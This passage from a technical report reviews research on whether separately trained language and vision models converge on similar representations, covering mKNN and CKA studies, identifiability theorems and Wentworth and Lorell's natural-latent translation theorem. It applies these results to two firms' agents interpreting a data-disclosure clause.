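5. For each input, they agree on the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours.

In its ideal form, the Platonic hypothesis is that models agree at the top of this chain, but the evidence from mKNN comes from the bottom. Two studies of the same pair of models can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

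Differences between the models' distances would be fairly harmless if both models put all the distances in the same order, because rescaling could then remove them. Shi and colleagues tested this by predicting the vision model's distances from the language model's. Allowing any increasing curve, rather than just a straight line, explained only about a tenth of a percent more of the discrepancy. So the models differ in which pairs of inputs they place closer together, which rescaling would not fix.

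### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a measure of local relations (mKNN) with measures of global distances (such as CKA), so their result might reflect either difference. To separate the two, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested both relations and distances at local and global scales, again on 204 pairs of language and vision models.

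For global relations they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. With 1,024 inputs the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. To bring in distances, they kept the shared neighbours or links and gave each a weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

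where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. At $\tau=0.1$, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for about 0.39 of a full match. At $\tau=0.01$ it counts for almost nothing, and even a 1% difference reduces the weight to 0.37.

The calibrated scores for relations exceeded chance at both scales in all 204 pairs and generally rose with capability. When distances were added at $\tau=0.1$, the local score fell to 39.2% of its original value and the global score to 34.9%. At $\tau=0.01$, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. A stricter test is bound to give lower scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but they also found that the rise with capability flattened, which is more informative. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models, and concluded that models converge on relations at both scales but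 much less on distances.

The evidence that global relations converge mostly repeats the evidence about nearest neighbours, a problem that the finding about distances doesn't have. The local and global scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs, and Shi and colleagues show why this was to be expected. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If it didn't, adding that link and removing a longer one would give a shorter tree. In their own measurements, such links made up about 88% of those that two models shared. The other shared links were more common than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size.

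### Coarse and fine agreement

Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 inputs, which may be too many to count as local. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 captioned images as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, mKNN fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million images and captions.

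In a small collection, a photograph's nearest neighbours are often only rough matches, because the collection contains nothing closer. In a large collection, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with captions that name the same make of car. Both sets of matches are sensible, but they don't overlap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the items within each category differently. They interpret the "local" agreement that survived calibration as agreement about these broad categories. They also report that agreement rises with language-model capability but levels off for recent models.

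Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale of the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues likewise found that the score stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. The two accounts seem compatible, because vision and language models may agree less on finer distinctions.

Koepke and colleagues found no such collapse between two models of the same kind. Shi and colleagues, using smaller collections, did find a decline between different vision models, though it was much slower than the decline between vision and language models. The difference between images and text therefore explains much of the disagreement over fine distinctions, but perhaps not all of it. Disputes under the firms' clause, like the one over postcodes, would mostly be about such distinctions.

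### A test on world models

A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action, for example how a rope will lie after a push. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models in five simulated environments. Each model had a fixed image encoder from one of four families and a predictor that learned from the encoder's output. All the predictors had the same design.

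Over ten passes through the training data, most predictors with transformer-based encoders moved closer to a reference model, as measured by mKNN, but the predictor with a ResNet encoder didn't. Li and colleagues also checked that the predictors weren't just reflecting similarities between the encoders. After one pass, the predictors were usually less alike than the encoders, but then they often became more alike. In several cases, a small trained adapter could join the layers of two predictors with little loss in planning performance.

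This supports the idea that learning to predict the same environment can make models more alike, but the predictors also shared their design, training data and objective, conditions that favour similarity. Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet result to architecture. The ResNet model was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, so its low capability could also explain the result.

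### Language models compared with one another

Two agents will usually both run on language models, which learn from overlapping text and have similar designs. As one would expect, two language models are more alike than a language model and a vision model. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, the largest recent comparison, Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied 23 language models from five families, with up to 32 billion parameters. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction in which changing a model's representation most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then checked whether words with similar directions in one model also have similar directions in another.

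Across 207 pairs of models from different families, average CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The comparison used debiased CKA and matched layers at set depths instead of searching for the best pair, so the distortions from width and depth do not explain the result. Ordinary representations of texts ending in the same words gave a similar score of 0.76.

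Murphy and Brostow also tested whether one model can use another's directions. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, applied it to the directions of 300 other words, and added the results to the second model's representations. This steered the second model towards the intended words 92% as effectively as the best unrestricted linear map. Because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles, the two models must share a good deal of geometry that affects their output. This is stronger evidence of convergence than a similarity score alone.

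However, it is better evidence of similarity than of convergence, because the similarity rose with model size only up to about one billion parameters and then levelled off. The words tested were also common ones that all five model families store as a single unit made up only of letters, which excludes "quasi-identifier". A direction that makes a model more likely to produce the word "harm" also doesn't determine which cases the model classifies as harm.

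Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models on whole sentences and found that the models agreed much less about similar sentences. On ordinary web text, the average RSA over all pairs of sentences was about 0.53. When they restricted the comparison to neighbouring sentences, while keeping each pair's rank among all pairs, the score fell to about 0.31 for neighbourhoods of 20% of the sentences and about 0.10 for neighbourhoods of 0.5%.

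Some of this drop may be statistical, because distances between neighbours vary less, and correlations tend to be lower over a narrower range. But a drop is not inevitable, since Wu and Khosla show with artificial data that their measure can also be higher in small neighbourhoods. The drop need not contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis, on which neighbourhoods are what models share. Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of similarity grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla compared the kinds within a given pair of models, so local agreement could be low and still be growing.

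The models agreed more when Wu and Khosla chose related sentences by their content instead of by their distance in the models. Among 50 paraphrases of the same sentence, the average RSA was 0.50, slightly above the 0.48 for unrelated sentences. Among sentences that describe the same relation between different people or things, it was 0.44. These sentences resemble the cases the firms' agents would face, where the same kind of disclosure involves different customers and fields. Agreement was lowest, at 0.33, among sentences that share only their grammatical form.

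Wu and Khosla also gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions, to see which alterations reduced the match most. Changes in logical scope, such as from "not all records are private" to "all records are not private", reduced the match more than changes in who did what to whom. This is mildly encouraging for a clause that depends on "neither", "any" and "unless", since it suggests that the models' representations reflect such differences. It doesn't show that two models would interpret an altered sentence the same way, because only one model in each pair received it.

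## Why would separately trained models come to represent things alike?

Two language models could represent things alike because both have picked up how the world works, because both learned from much the same web pages, or because both are transformers. We can't tell which from a similarity score alone. The cause matters to the two firms because it affects whether the similarity would extend to new cases and survive further training.

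### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why training might push models towards the same representation. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A model that only has to tell vans from bicycles could just count wheels, but that wouldn't be enough if it also had to judge loads and read number plates. Predicting text involves many tasks, since the next word may depend on grammar, arithmetic or geography. On this account, models trained on more varied tasks should be more alike, while specialised systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common.

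Another reason is capacity. If some representation is best for a given objective, small models may be unable to learn it and may learn different approximations instead, while large models can learn it. Larger models should therefore be more alike even if their data and tasks stay the same. Small experiments support this. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, trained pairs of networks to match patches from the top and bottom halves of photographs. The networks became more alike, up to a linear map, as their layers grew from 64 to 8,192 units.

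Huh and colleagues expect models to represent things alike even when they have far more parameters than their tasks require. Such models could fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways, which might make their representations differ. But deep networks tend to find simple fits, and the researchers think this tendency gets stronger with size.

These pressures are hard to tell apart in practice because larger models usually also train on more data. They also don't imply that the shared representation describes the world, since two models could converge on the best way to predict text, which includes fiction, advertising and mistakes.

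### From co-occurrence to similarity

Huh and colleagues use a mathematical argument to link representations to the world. They treat the world as a sequence of separate events, each producing one observation in every "sense", such as a photograph in one and a written log entry in another. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations from one sense and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs.

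Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a genuine pair consists of $a$ and $b$, let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their separate probabilities, and let $q$ be the share of genuine pairs in the training data. When the learner sees $a$ and $b$, the odds that the pair is genuine are

$$\frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)P(b)}$$

The learner scores the pair by the inner product of its two vectors, and training pushes this score towards the logarithm of the odds. If training succeeds completely,

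$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}+\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair.

For example, suppose a camera watches a delivery depot while a clerk keeps a log. A van is loading a quarter of the time and unloading a quarter of the time, and the yard is quiet for the other half. With base-2 logarithms and two genuine pairs for every random one, the constant is 1, and the inner products are:

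| Pair of events | Genuine pairs (of 16) | Random pairs (of 16) | PMI | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading, loading | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unloading, unloading | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loading, unloading | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Loading, quiet | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Unloading, quiet | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Quiet, quiet | 6 | 4 | 0.58 | 1.58 |

The vectors for loading and unloading are 60 degrees apart, and the vector for the quiet yard is at right angles to both. If each event always produces its own distinctive photograph and log entry, the counts for photographs and for entries are the same. A model trained only on the photographs and a model trained only on the log would therefore learn the same inner products. Their vectors could differ by a rotation or reflection, but neither affects CKA or mKNN, so the two models would get perfect scores.

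Huh and colleagues tested this with real data on colours. They counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately measured how far apart language models place 20 colour words. Both methods arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them. Colour is a favourable case, though, because text and photographs both carry a lot of information about how colours relate.

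Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that PMI explains why real models are similar. Co-occurrence may differ between training sets. Vectors of a few thousand numbers can reproduce the PMI of billions of observations only if the PMI values have a simple structure, and the researchers know of no evidence for one. Training also often adjusts a scaling factor, and this changes which representation is best. Finally, the argument is about contrastive learners, and it is less clear whether it applies to language models. This last objection matters most for the two firms, because their agents run on language models.

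### When observations lose information

The argument also requires that observations lose no information. Suppose the clerk writes "busy" for both loading and unloading. The log then has only two kinds of entry, and a model trained on it has one vector for "busy" and another for "quiet". The camera's model still has separate vectors for loading and unloading, 60 degrees apart. A longer log or a larger model wouldn't help, because the log doesn't record the difference between loading and unloading.

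A belief in freedom of speech is a harder case, because a sentence can express it but a picture can't. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two models' inputs share limits how alike the models can be. In line with this, they found that longer captions raised similarity. They had a language model shorten very detailed descriptions to various lengths, so the captions for an image differed mainly in how much detail they kept.

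But the longer captions added visible detail, so the test doesn't show that more detail would help with a belief. A screenshot could show a customer record of the kind in the firms' clause, but no picture could show that a disclosure was "necessary", since that depends on what would have happened without it.

Two language models avoid this problem because both learn from text, but they may share a different one. Two models trained on the clerk's log would match each other perfectly, yet neither could distinguish loading from unloading.

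### Equal predictions and equal representations

A result about language models themselves comes from identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's predictions determine its internals. Roeder and colleagues consider models that predict the next token $y$ after a text $x$ from the inner product of two vectors, the last-layer representation $f(x)$ and a vector $g(y)$ for the token:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

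Suppose that models 1 and 2 give every token the same probability after every text. Then the ratio between the probabilities of a token $y_i$ and a fixed token $y_0$ is also the same in both. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

$$f_1(x)\cdot\big(g_1(y_i)-g_1(y_0)\big)=f_2(x)\cdot\big(g_2(y_i)-g_2(y_0)\big)$$

If the representations have $M$ numbers each, $M$ different tokens give $M$ such equations. With the differences between token vectors as the columns of matrices $L_1$ and $L_2$,

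$$L_1^\top f_1(x)=L_2^\top f_2(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f_1(x)=(L_1^\top)^{-1}L_2^\top f_2(x)$$

The matrix is the same for every text, so the two representations differ only by a linear map. The proof requires $M$ tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which is easy to satisfy when a model has tens of thousands of tokens and a representation with far fewer dimensions. In a test on four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, Roeder and colleagues found that the last layers were more linearly related than three earlier layers, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

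The theorem is of limited use to the firms. A linear map can stretch some directions more than others, so two models could satisfy the theorem and still differ in which cases they represent as closest. The proof also assumes that both models have the same tokens and equally wide representations, which is often untrue of models from different companies. More importantly, the firms need to infer equal predictions from similar representations, and the theorem supports only the reverse. If two agents' models made equal predictions, the agents would reach each verdict with the same probability, whatever their representations looked like.

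Real models' predictions are at best nearly equal, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations. They measured the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions are equal. In their construction, each model places inputs with the same correct answer in a cluster near that answer's vector, but the two models arrange the clusters differently. Lengthening all the answer vectors makes both models assign higher probabilities to the same answers without moving the clusters. As the length went from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001 (1 would be a perfect linear match).

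Roeder and colleagues' proof fails here because it relies on the ratios between the probabilities of all answers, and very unlikely answers hardly affect the KL divergence. If a model is sure that a picture shows a cat or a dog, its accuracy barely depends on whether "spaceship" or "chair" is third most likely.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in trained image classifiers. They trained the same network twice on photographs in ten classes, limiting its representations to two numbers. The test losses were almost identical, at 1.19 and 1.18, but one model placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. Equally good models can therefore represent the same classes differently. The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because the two models' predictions differed, with a divergence of about 1.1. Two numbers also leave little room for ten classes,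 and in simulations, wider networks had more similar representations.

They also devised a stricter measure of the distance between two models' predictions, which gives more weight to unlikely answers. They proved that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the models' representational dissimilarity is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is how many numbers each representation contains. With 4,096 numbers, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1/8,000. Their image classifiers' predictions were too far apart for the guarantee to apply, even with only two numbers per representation.

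### The same text and the same design

A simpler explanation is that models represent things alike because they learned from the same material. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out that several major families of language models trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. To test whether such overlap makes models alike, they trained pairs of small models and varied the share of training examples each pair had in common. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly all their settings, including those with small language models.

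They also varied the overlap in tasks while training both models on the same images of coloured shapes and digits. At the lowest overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the highest, both learned to name shape, digit and colour. CKA again rose with overlap, which shows that shared data isn't the only cause. But each model also had more tasks to learn at the higher levels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing tasks from that of having more of them, which is the effect Huh and colleagues' argument is about. Similarity followed overlap most closely when data and tasks overlapped together, as they do for commercial language models. All the models were small, and the two in each pair had the same architecture.

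Architecture may matter too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random parameters were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. The paper concludes that training drives models apart, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and the shared statistics of language. The claim that training drives models apart seems too strong. Even an untrained network may give similar vectors to texts that share words, so training could replace a trivial similarity with a more meaningful one while the score falls. Architecture also can't easily explain why Murphy and Brostow could steer one model with another's word directions after a rotation, since random parameters give two models no common arrangement of words.

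Bangachev and colleagues offer an account with room for several causes. They treat a representation as a sum of directions for an input's attributes, plus noise:

$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\eta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. $Z(X)$ lists which attributes the input has and is the same for all models. The attribute weights $M(X)$, the directions $A$ and the noise $\eta$ differ between models. Inputs that share many attributes are close together in any good model, but the distances depend on each model's weights and directions. This would explain why models agree on neighbours more than on distances.

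If the noise comes from a lack of training data, models should agree less on rare words. Bangachev and colleagues tested this on common English words, sorted by frequency into groups of 500, and found that neighbour overlap fell steadily as the words became rarer. The decline was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the frequency, as expected from ordinary sampling error. The decline persisted when they used only words that every model stores as a single token, or only one part of speech. Across 435 pairs of representations, similarity also increased with the size of the smaller training set in the pair. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the pattern may be weaker in the largest models.

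This doesn't settle whether the common source is the world or the text, because more text about something is also more evidence about it. The best evidence that it is the world is still the similarity between language and vision models, which share no training files. But people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so both kinds of model may reflect how people divide up the world. Landau and Keren argue that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Shared text seems likely to explain much of the similarity between two language models, though no experiment has measured how much.

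### If the common ground is the corpus

If the firms' agents agree mainly because they learned from the same corpus, they may share its mistakes. Suppose many web pages treat data as anonymous once the names are removed. Both agents might then consider a table of postcodes and birth dates harmless, and the firms couldn't discover the error by comparing the agents. Larger models might not correct it either, since Huh and colleagues expect them to exaggerate the biases in their data less but still reflect them.

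The agreement could also be more fragile. If firm A trained its agent further on its own legal files, the two agents would have less training data in common and might come to interpret "quasi-identifier" differently. If the agents represent things alike because they learned about the same world, that would give some protection, at least for terms that facts can settle, because both agents' data would still be about the same facts.

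For "serious harm", however, a shared corpus may be the more useful common ground. No observation of the world establishes by itself that losing a week's wages is serious. The firms need a common usage, and models learn usage from text. But insurers, doctors and courts use the phrase differently, and two models could learn all of these uses from the same pages and still apply different ones to the clause.

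## When must one agent's concepts be translatable into another's?

Similarity scores describe only the models and inputs tested, and shared training text may explain much of the similarity. The two firms would have better reason for confidence if any two agents that predict the same data well had to share certain concepts. Researchers studying natural abstractions are trying to establish this, partly by proving theorems about agents whose internal variables may be completely different.

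### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, divided the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information about it that matters far away.
2. Human compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
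3. Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

The first claim is the easiest to accept. *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, gives the example of a water bottle, which contains something like $10^{23}$ particles but whose position and orientation can be given in six numbers. Most other details never affect anything far away, because noise and chaos wipe them out. If balls bounce in a closed box for long enough, the total energy, number of balls and volume of the box stay the same, but nobody can work out from the balls' present positions where each one started.

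The other two claims don't follow from the first. The world might have compact summaries that some learners miss, or that learners find but people have no words for. The firms' agents need convergence to understand each other, and they also need human compatibility for their shared concepts to match what the firms' lawyers meant.

In the interview, Wentworth supports the hypothesis by pointing to how babies learn words. A baby can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, although there are astronomically many ways to sort images into apples and everything else. The baby must therefore already have a short list of things a word might mean, and adults must have much the same list. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but they may do so because they share a brain design. In *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023)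 consider similarities between human minds only weak evidence about minds in general.

They also separate two ideas. One is that many systems learn similar abstractions. The other, which the theorems address, is that these abstractions consist of redundant information, meaning information that an observer could recover from many different parts of a system. A gear's rotation speed is redundant because it can be recovered from any small patch of the gear, while the velocity of a single atom is not. Someone could accept that learners converge and still doubt that redundancy is the right mathematical description.

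### Same predictions, different internal variables

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two Bayesian agents, A and B, which assign probabilities and update them on evidence. The agents observe data with at least two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each explains the data by a latent, a variable it doesn't observe directly. For example, the parts might be the delays of two delivery vans on the same morning, and the latent might be the amount of traffic.

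The agents' models, $M^A$ and $M^B$, give every possible observation the same probability:

$$P[X=x\mid M^A]=P[X=x\mid M^B]\quad\text{for all }x$$

Their latents, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$, can still differ considerably, because many internal explanations can lead to the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell ask when agent A can be sure that its latent is a function of B's, so that anyone who knew $\Lambda^B$ could work out $\Lambda^A$. The answer depends on two conditions.

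A latent satisfies mediation if the parts of the data are independent given the latent:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\,P[X_2\mid\Lambda]$$

If traffic is the only thing that the two vans' delays have in common, then someone who knows how heavy it was learns nothing more about one van from the other. A latent satisfies redundancy if each part of the data is enough to determine it, so that for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$

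$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Mediation ensures that it contains everything the parts share, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else. A complete record of both vans' journeys would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct it from one van. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk carry no further information about those in a distant one.

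### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each agent's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ under that agent's own model. They prove that agent A can then guarantee that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whichever latent B uses, if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is a natural latent over $X_1$ and $X_2$. Since mediation is already assumed, the remaining condition is that $\Lambda^A$ satisfies redundancy.

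To see why redundancy is enough, suppose that B's latent has the value $\lambda$. Redundancy makes it possible to compute $\Lambda^A$ from either part of the data, and because the agents make the same predictions, B's model also implies that the two computations always agree. The parts are independent given $\lambda$, so for any value $v$

$$P[\Lambda^A=v\mid\lambda]=P[f_1(X_1)=v\mid\lambda]\;P[f_2(X_2)=v\mid\lambda]=P[\Lambda^A=v\mid\lambda]^2$$

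Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each value of B's latent either rules $v$ out or makes it certain. B's latent therefore determines A's.

Redundancy is also necessary, because B's latent might be a copy of $X_1$. This satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows $X_1$ can't learn anything more about it from $X_2$. A's latent must then be a function of $X_1$ alone. But B might have copied $X_2$ instead, so A's latent must also be a function of $X_2$ alone.

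These conditions are the most general ones in the sense that no weaker condition would guarantee translation for every latent B might use. If A knew more about B, for example that both run on similar networks trained on similar text, translation might be possible without a natural latent. If both agents' latents are natural, each latent is a function of the other.

Real data rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, with errors measured in bits. The mediation error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}$ is the information that the two parts still share given B's latent. The redundancy error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$ is the uncertainty about A's latent that remains after seeing only one part. The uncertainty about A's latent given B's is then at most

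$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$$

A natural latent may not exist. For example, two flips of a coin of unknown bias have none. Neither flip determines the other, so an observer could compute the same quantity from either flip only if that quantity were a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the flips tend to match.

### A coin with a bias of 0.6

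For longer runs of flips, the coin's bias (its chance of landing heads) is an approximate natural latent. Suppose the bias is 0.6 and someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. The share of heads in each batch has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/1000}\approx0.0155$, so we can estimate the bias to about plus or minus 0.03 from either batch alone, and redundancy holds approximately.

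A batch of 1,000 flips cannot determine the bias to ten decimal places, so the latent has to be a rounded version of it. Finer rounding worsens redundancy, because the two batches more often give different values. Coarser rounding worsens mediation, because the batches still share some information about where the bias lies within the rounded interval.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case numerically, in which the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Agent A's latent records only whether the first 1,000 flips contained more heads or more tails. The second batch usually has the same majority, so the redundancy error is only about 0.058 bits. Most of this error comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of the possibilities. If agent B's latent is the bias, the mediation error is zero, and by the theorem the bias determines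 the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

Now suppose the agents have to decide whether the coin is "seriously biased". Agent A uses the term for any bias above 0.55, and agent B for any bias above 0.65. After seeing both batches, they both estimate the bias at about 0.6, so A says the coin is seriously biased and B says it isn't. More flips wouldn't help them agree, because if the true bias is 0.6, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 1,000 flips would give an estimate below 0.55, and the same is true for an estimate above 0.65.

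The theorem allows this. "Bias above 0.55" isn't a natural latent, because two batches of flips from the same coin remain correlated even given that its bias is in that range. But it does approximately satisfy redundancy, and the first half of the proof uses nothing else about A's latent. B's estimate of the bias therefore determines A's verdict, and B could predict that verdict if it knew A's cut-off. The flips, however, give B no reason to choose 0.55 over 0.65. The theorem guarantees that B has the information it needs to express A's concept, but not that B will use A's word in the same way.

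### The four terms of the clause

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss contracts, so applying their conditions to the firms' clause is this report's analysis. Applying them means choosing, for each term, two parts of the data that both agents can predict.

The concept "customer record" largely meets the conditions for translatability. Suppose a file has 2,000 rows and the agents treat each half as one part. An agent can tell from either half whether the rows describe customers, parcels or vans. Once it knows the kind of table, the details of one half reveal little about the details of the other. The kind of table is therefore roughly a natural latent, and it usually settles whether the file contains customer records. A few cases remain unclear, such as whether someone who opened an account but never ordered anything counts as a customer.

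Separate parts of the data can also each contain evidence of how identifying a set of fields is, but only if the agent divides the data suitably. An agent can estimate how many people share a given postcode, date of birth and sex from either of two large samples of the population. If the parts are columns instead of samples, this redundancy fails, because neither the postcodes nor the birth dates alone show how many people share the combination. Even with suitable samples, the data don't determine how few people must share a combination before it counts as a quasi-identifier, or whether to take into account what the recipient already knows. Agents A and B disagreed on that last point about the table of postcodes.

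"Necessary" raises a different problem, because two agents can agree about everything they observe and still disagree about whether a disclosure was necessary. Suppose that whenever an alert warns of fraud, an agent discloses a record, the bank freezes the account, and the fraud stops. A and B both predict this sequence perfectly, but in A's model the disclosure stops the fraud, while in B's model the bank would have frozen the account anyway. The theorem assumes agreement only about what the agents observe, so it can't resolve this disagreement unless they also have data on alerts where nobody disclosed anything.

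"Serious harm", like "seriously biased", depends on a cut-off. The size of a customer's loss may be close to a natural latent, since the bank statement and the customer's complaint both reveal it, but neither document contains the cut-off. The agents could try to infer it from how people use the phrase. Two large collections of legal texts might well give similar estimates of how often writers call the loss of a week's wages serious. But an agent that knew the figure was 40% would still have to decide whether the clause covers such a loss. The firms could avoid this by writing an amount of money into the clause, so that the agents would only have to agree on the size of the loss.

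### When the predictions are only nearly equal

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is strong for models from different companies. The paper's error terms cover mediation and redundancy, but not small differences between the agents' predictions, and these can matter a great deal.

Two agents can make nearly the same predictions even though one agent's latent doesn't determine the other's. Suppose 99% of files are blank. In A's model, both halves of each remaining file contain the same random 1,000-bit key, while in B's model they contain two unrelated keys. The probabilities that the agents give to any event differ by at most one percentage point. The shared key is an exact natural latent in A's model. B's model has no shared key, so B's latent can just record whether the file is blank, which leaves an average of $0.01\times1000=10$ bits of A's latent undetermined. Similarly,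 in identifiability theory, nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations.

The assumption is easier to defend because it only has to hold for the data in question. Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about any other observations. One agent could be much better than the other at predicting traffic or share prices, and the theorem would still apply to customer files if both agents predicted the files equally well. The firms could check this by comparing the agents' predictions on the kinds of file the clause covers.

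The approximate theorem has another weakness that affects rare terms in particular, which is that its errors are averages. Suppose 1% of files contain a quasi-identifier. Before looking at a file, an agent's uncertainty about whether it contains one is

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01-0.99\log_2 0.99\approx0.08\ \text{bits}$$

This is less than the 0.12 bits in the coin example, so a guarantee as tight as the one there would hold even if B's latent contained no information about quasi-identifiers. An average neighbour score can hide the same failure, and in both cases the firms would have to examine the rare files separately.

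### From theorems to trained networks

The translation theorem applies to agents that already have suitable latents, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out in 2023 that no theorem supported the claim that many kinds of system learn the same abstractions, and the 2025 theorem doesn't fill this gap. Wentworth conceded in his AXRP interview that the mathematics didn't yet address which agents would converge.

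Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons, neither of them a proof, to expect learners to find natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts of the data, so a system that must make predictions through a narrow channel would tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which makes it useful to a system that must cope with missing or faulty inputs. Both reasons seem plausible for neural networks.

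Good performance alone wouldn't guarantee that an agent's concepts can be translated into another's. Wentworth noted in the AXRP interview that a system could encrypt its inputs, carry what looks like noise through its middle layers, decrypt the result at the end and still behave optimally. He expects training to favour solutions that keep working when the data or parameters change slightly, and he expects those solutions to use natural abstractions. If he's right, this would be a reason to expect convergence even between models that weren't trained on the same web pages.

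Encryption also illustrates a gap that Chan, Lang and Jenner see in the theory. The theorems are about information, and information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. If one agent's latent were a strongly encrypted copy of the other's, each would be a function of the other, but one of the agents could never carry out the translation in practice. Agents that must decide within seconds whether to release a file need a translation they can carry out in that time. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

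The choice of parts is another difficulty, and it caused the trouble with "quasi-identifier". Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of a fixed point. Either particle's position reveals the side, so this information is redundant. Physicists might equally describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, which removes the redundancy. Physical space arguably provides a preferred division, because distant things affect each other only through what lies between them. This works fairly well for water bottles and gases, but a database has no such spatial structure. The firms' agents would have to agree on how to divide it, and the theorem assumes that they do.

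One of the 2023 objections is now much weaker. The best-established result at the time was Wentworth's telephone theorem. When information passes along a chain of variables, whatever survives in the limit of an infinitely long chain must pass perfectly from link to link. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that useful abstractions belong to finite distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing next to the machine but not to anyone in another galaxy. The translation theorem, by contrast, needs only two finite pieces of data and gives an explicit bound on the error.

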